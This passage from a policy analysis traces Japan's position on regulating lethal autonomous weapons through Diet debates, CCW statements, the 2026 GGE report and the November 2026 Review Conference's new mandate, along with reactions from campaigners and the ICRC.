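The case for American influence is more circumstantial. Akimoto infers it from the alliance, from American investment in military AI and from reports that Japan was developing military drones with the United States and Israel. Japan's disarmament mission in Geneva says it works on the rules with its ally and like-minded states. But Japan joined the landmine and cluster munition treaties without the United States. Kaneko also distinguishes Japan, which favours a political declaration, from the United States, which relies on existing law, though he considers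 their positions compatible.

Akimoto's comparison with nuclear weapons supports the ministry's position better than the critics' precedents do. In 2017, 122 countries supported a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but the nuclear-armed states have not signed it. Japan opposed it, arguing that it would widen the gap between nuclear and non-nuclear countries. Akimoto expects a LAWS treaty without the United States and Russia to have limited effect for similar reasons.

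He still wants Japan to lead. In The Diplomat's *Clash of Killer Robots?*, he proposes a political declaration that states could later upgrade to a binding agreement. His academic article uses the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a model, which the General Assembly adopted in 1948 and followed with a binding covenant in 1966. An 18-year gap is long when states hope to regulate a weapon before it spreads. The plan also needs support from governments that want a treaty, and Kaneko doubts they would accept a declaration without a guarantee of treaty talks.

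### What ministers have told the Diet

Members of Japan's parliament, the Diet, have asked about LAWS since 2015, but in the exchanges Akimoto describes, ministers mostly did not answer the question about a treaty. In the clearest case, on 5 December 2017, Kuniko Inoguchi, a governing-party lawmaker and former disarmament ambassador, asked the government to support negotiations on legal regulation and suggested a sixth CCW protocol. Masahisa Sato, the state minister for foreign affairs, replied that the government recognised that LAWS could affect security and had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. By Akimoto's account, he did not address the protocol.

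Foreign Minister Taro Kono was similarly noncommittal in 2018, promising to take part constructively in the CCW discussions so that states could reach a shared understanding. That February, Defence Minister Itsunori Onodera told Kiyohiko Toyama of Komeito, then the junior coalition party, that his ministry had no plans to develop LAWS but would research AI for defence equipment to improve safety and reduce the burden on personnel.

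Akimoto concludes that a legal ban had bipartisan support in the Diet, but his examples are more mixed. In March 2019, a Komeito team proposed to Kono that Japan lead on a political declaration or a code of conduct, which is close to what the Foreign Ministry later favoured. Yamazoe went further in December 2026, telling the Upper House committee that Japan should lead in making legally binding rules. Shimbun Akahata did not report a minister's reply.

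## Has Japan's position changed, and what was decided in November 2026?

Japan's position has changed little since 2024. Its officials now ask for "universal" rules as well as effective ones. In 2025 and 2026 they omitted their earlier remark that legal bindingness is not what the talks need, but they did not ask for a treaty. The Review Conference postponed deciding whether the rules should be legally binding. It told the GGE to draft an instrument by 2028 and to make a recommendation on that question then.

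### What Japan said between 2019 and 2026

The pledge that Ambassador Takamizawa repeated in March 2019 applied to Japan's own arsenal. He also mentioned "positive effects" of autonomous weapons under human oversight, such as saving labour and reducing collateral damage, according to *In 'Killer Robots' debate, Japan shuns fully automated arms*.

The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries "blocked any advancement" in the talks towards legally binding measures at the Review Conference of December 2021. This is the clearest evidence that Japan has resisted a treaty rather than just declining to ask for one. It doesn't show that Japan would have held out alone, since several governments objected and any one of them could have blocked progress under the consensus rule.

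The 2024 working paper turned the pledge into a rule for every country, but it was vaguer about control than Japan had been in 2019.

Japan submitted a written statement to the CCW's annual meeting of November 2025, which lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. In the statement, Japan (2025) described the security environment as "extremely severe", rather than "challenging" as in the 2024 paper. Japan promised to spare no effort in forming effective rules before the Review Conference, and said the GGE had a vital role in developing international rules on LAWS.

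On 7 September 2026, Japan's disarmament ambassador, Tomiko Ichikawa, told the committee preparing the Review Conference that Japan wants norms that are "both universal and effective" (*Statement delivered by Ambassador ICHIKAWA Tomiko*, 2026). She said states should work towards rules that "can command consensus", which would help to make them effective. She considered it essential to continue "substantive discussions" in the CCW, and did not mention negotiations. A statement by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, mainly about nuclear arms, also strongly supported "advancing discussions" on LAWS in the CCW.

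The 2025 and 2026 statements contain neither the 2024 phrase about being legally binding nor the pledge. These omissions are weak evidence of a change in position, because both texts are short and cover the whole convention, including landmines and unpaid dues. Nobody takes Ichikawa's omission of the pledge to mean that Japan has withdrawn it. The emphasis on universal rules could even count against a treaty, since a protocol that Russia and the United States refused to join wouldn't be universal. Japan doesn't credit campaigners with any change in its wording in any of these statements.

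### The report that Japan welcomed

Ichikawa spoke three days after the GGE adopted its final report by consensus. The group had met formally for 30 days over three years. The report contains the text of elements, the group's draft contents for a possible instrument. The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it on 8 September, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

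Much of the report resembles the restrictions in Japan's 2024 paper. As 日本時事新聞 summarises it, states should

- operate LAWS under responsible human command and control,
- limit the types of target and the scale, duration and area of an operation,
- be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible, and
- guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too much.

The report also makes clear that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

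Several governments thought the group had given up too much to reach consensus. Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes "at last minute". Brazil said the text had lost references to reliability, predictability and traceability that were in every earlier version, and that the language on prohibitions was weaker. Only days before, Human Rights Watch had urged states to keep those references. By the chair's account, the report keeps some of the idea, since it still requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

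Japan called the report a "remarkable outcome" and, a little surprisingly, expressed no regret about the cuts. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC argued in a working paper that the GGE had failed to agree on the content of any prohibitions or restrictions and had only reaffirmed general principles of IHL. France disagreed and saw "clear prohibitions" in the text. If the ICRC is right, the report also lacks the second prohibition Japan proposed in 2024, on weapons that operate completely without human involvement.

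The day after Ichikawa's speech, governments discussed the GGE's next mandate. Japan's delegation repeated that talks should continue in the CCW, with its 128 parties "including major players". South Korea took almost the same position. Singapore explained the reasoning more fully, saying many would consider a legally binding instrument the "gold standard", but a premature one without the leading military powers would hardly be effective.

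South Africa also wanted to keep the talks in the CCW and warned against moving them, but it asked for a clear mandate to negotiate. Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and the Philippines asked for a negotiating mandate too. Japan's preference for the CCW therefore doesn't explain why it asked only for more discussion.

### What a vote at the United Nations would mean

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so states that want a treaty can win votes there that they cannot win in Geneva. On 29 October 2026, its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a draft resolution on LAWS by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against it, according to 日本時事新聞.

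Japan was not among the five countries that voted no, so it voted yes, abstained or did not vote. Which of these it did is unconfirmed, as are its votes on the 2023, 2024 and 2025 resolutions.

A yes vote would not bind Japan, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. The 2025 resolution called on CCW parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025). A government could support that while hoping the negotiation would produce a political declaration. The 2026 draft went further and called on the parties to start negotiating an instrument. A government that voted for it and then asked in Geneva only for continued discussion would find its position hard to explain. However, "instrument" could still mean a non-binding text as well as a treaty.

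A government can vote yes without supporting a legally binding instrument. Campaigners count 130 states in favour of one, so at least 33 of the 163 governments that voted yes are not on their list.

### Is Japan on the campaigners' lists?

The figure of 130 comes from Automated Decision Research, Stop Killer Robots' research team, which tracks what governments say. In *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the team also counted 76 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text of elements, up from 46 at the end of 2025. Another 26 joined at the GGE's session in March 2026 and four more at its last session, which ended on 4 September.

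Whether Japan is on either list is unconfirmed, but nothing in its statements would qualify it for one. It has said that the talks do not need to produce a legally binding outcome, and in September it asked for discussions. The researchers name Japan among the 26 countries that spoke most often at the March session. Of those, 13 support a binding instrument, eight do not and five have not declared a position. Support is therefore weaker among the most active participants than among states in general, which gives some backing to the Foreign Ministry's concern about who would join a treaty.

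Some of the 76 have not explicitly backed a legal instrument, so the group is not a bloc of treaty supporters. The 76 also endorsed versions of the text that predate the final week's cuts, although Brazil, Mexico and others still considered the weakened text a good enough basis.

Seventy of the 76 are parties to the CCW, more than the 65 needed to call a negotiating conference under Article 8 of the convention. Stop Killer Robots had recommended this route if a state blocked consensus, and Panama suggested in September that states explore it. If all 70 agreed, they could call a conference without Japan's support, but a government's willingness to negotiate on a text in the GGE doesn't commit it to that step.

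### Three ideas for the next mandate

Everybody at the Review Conference, held from 16 to 20 November, expected the GGE to continue in some form, but governments disagreed about what it should produce. On the opening day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported that the US and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules, in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*.

The United States proposed a non-binding text in a working paper of 4 November, arguing that states could adopt it without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military practice changed. A treaty would also create separate legal regimes for the countries that ratified it and those that did not, as Edwards reported. The United States denied that anyone had shown a need for new prohibitions, and claimed that autonomous functions, used appropriately, can reduce the risk to civilians. These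 arguments overlap with Japan's, but in 2026 Japan did not state outright, as the United States did, that the result should not be binding.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama replied on 13 November with a plan for a new protocol. They wanted the GGE to settle the remaining disputes while negotiating instead of discussing them again. Their timetable was close to the one-year mandate Stop Killer Robots had asked for. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also submitted a paper calling for a binding instrument.

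In September, Britain, France and Germany had neither insisted on a treaty nor ruled one out. France said the new mandate could be to negotiate a future instrument, but offered to work towards any mandate that everyone could accept. Germany spoke of a "meaningful instrument" and Britain of a mandate building on the GGE's results. Of the three ideas, leaving the legal form open was the closest to Japan's position.

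日本時事新聞 compares the main proposals with the outcome, using the conference's own documents.

| | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| The seven states | A new protocol | Draft to the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| A further proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft to the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
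| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

### What the conference decided

On 20 November, the conference endorsed the text of elements and gave the GGE a new two-year mandate. The group is to draw up, by consensus, an instrument "without prejudging its nature" that sets out the IHL principles and requirements that apply to LAWS and how states should implement them. It must also consider whether the law itself needs to be codified and developed. In its report, the group will recommend what legal status and form the instrument should have, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

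The decision does not contain the word "negotiate". *International Treaty to Regulate AI Weapons Fails to Reach Agreement*, a report by the Japanese broadcaster TBS published in English by News On Japan, nevertheless said that countries had failed to agree on a treaty and would "continue negotiations" for two years. The dispute in November was over whether to start negotiating a treaty, not over the treaty itself, and those who wanted to start lost.

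Supporters of a treaty did gain a stronger mandate. The previous one was to formulate elements of an instrument, and the new one is to write the instrument. The GGE must also make a recommendation on the instrument's legal status by 2028, so states that would rather avoid a protocol can no longer leave that question to a later body. But the group must adopt its report by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a recommendation for a protocol, and treaty supporters could block one for a declaration.

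The parties struggled to reach even this modest result. They could not agree on the conference's agenda or rules of procedure, and they dropped the opening part of the final declaration. The final document does not record who objected. The GGE will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027.

The decision is close to what Ichikawa had requested for Japan. The GGE continues its work inside the CCW, by consensus, building on what it has already achieved. Japan did not necessarily bring this about, since the outcome was also roughly the least that governments on both sides could accept.

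日本時事新聞 lists Japan among the participants but could not confirm from the published documents what the Japanese delegation said, and no Japanese statement from the conference has been found. The September statements are therefore the best evidence of the position Japan took into the meeting, but they can't show whether it spoke for or against the seven-state plan there.

### Reactions from the critics and the Red Cross

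On 12 November 2026, before the decision, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* that failing to act decisively would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to rapidly advancing military technologies. A mandate without negotiations falls well short of the action the group wanted.

Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots announced its own tally of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The figure is lower than 130 because the larger number includes all government statements since the monitoring began. Afterwards, activists blamed the military powers for the weak result.

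The ICRC is not part of the campaign but wants much the same outcome. On 18 November, in its *Autonomous weapons* (2026), it urged governments to secure meaningful human control without further delay. Three days later, according to 日本時事新聞, it called the result a missed opportunity. It again asked for a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restrict the rest. The ICRC was also encouraged that an overwhelming majority of the states there had spoken in favour of negotiations, which it considered a strong signal.
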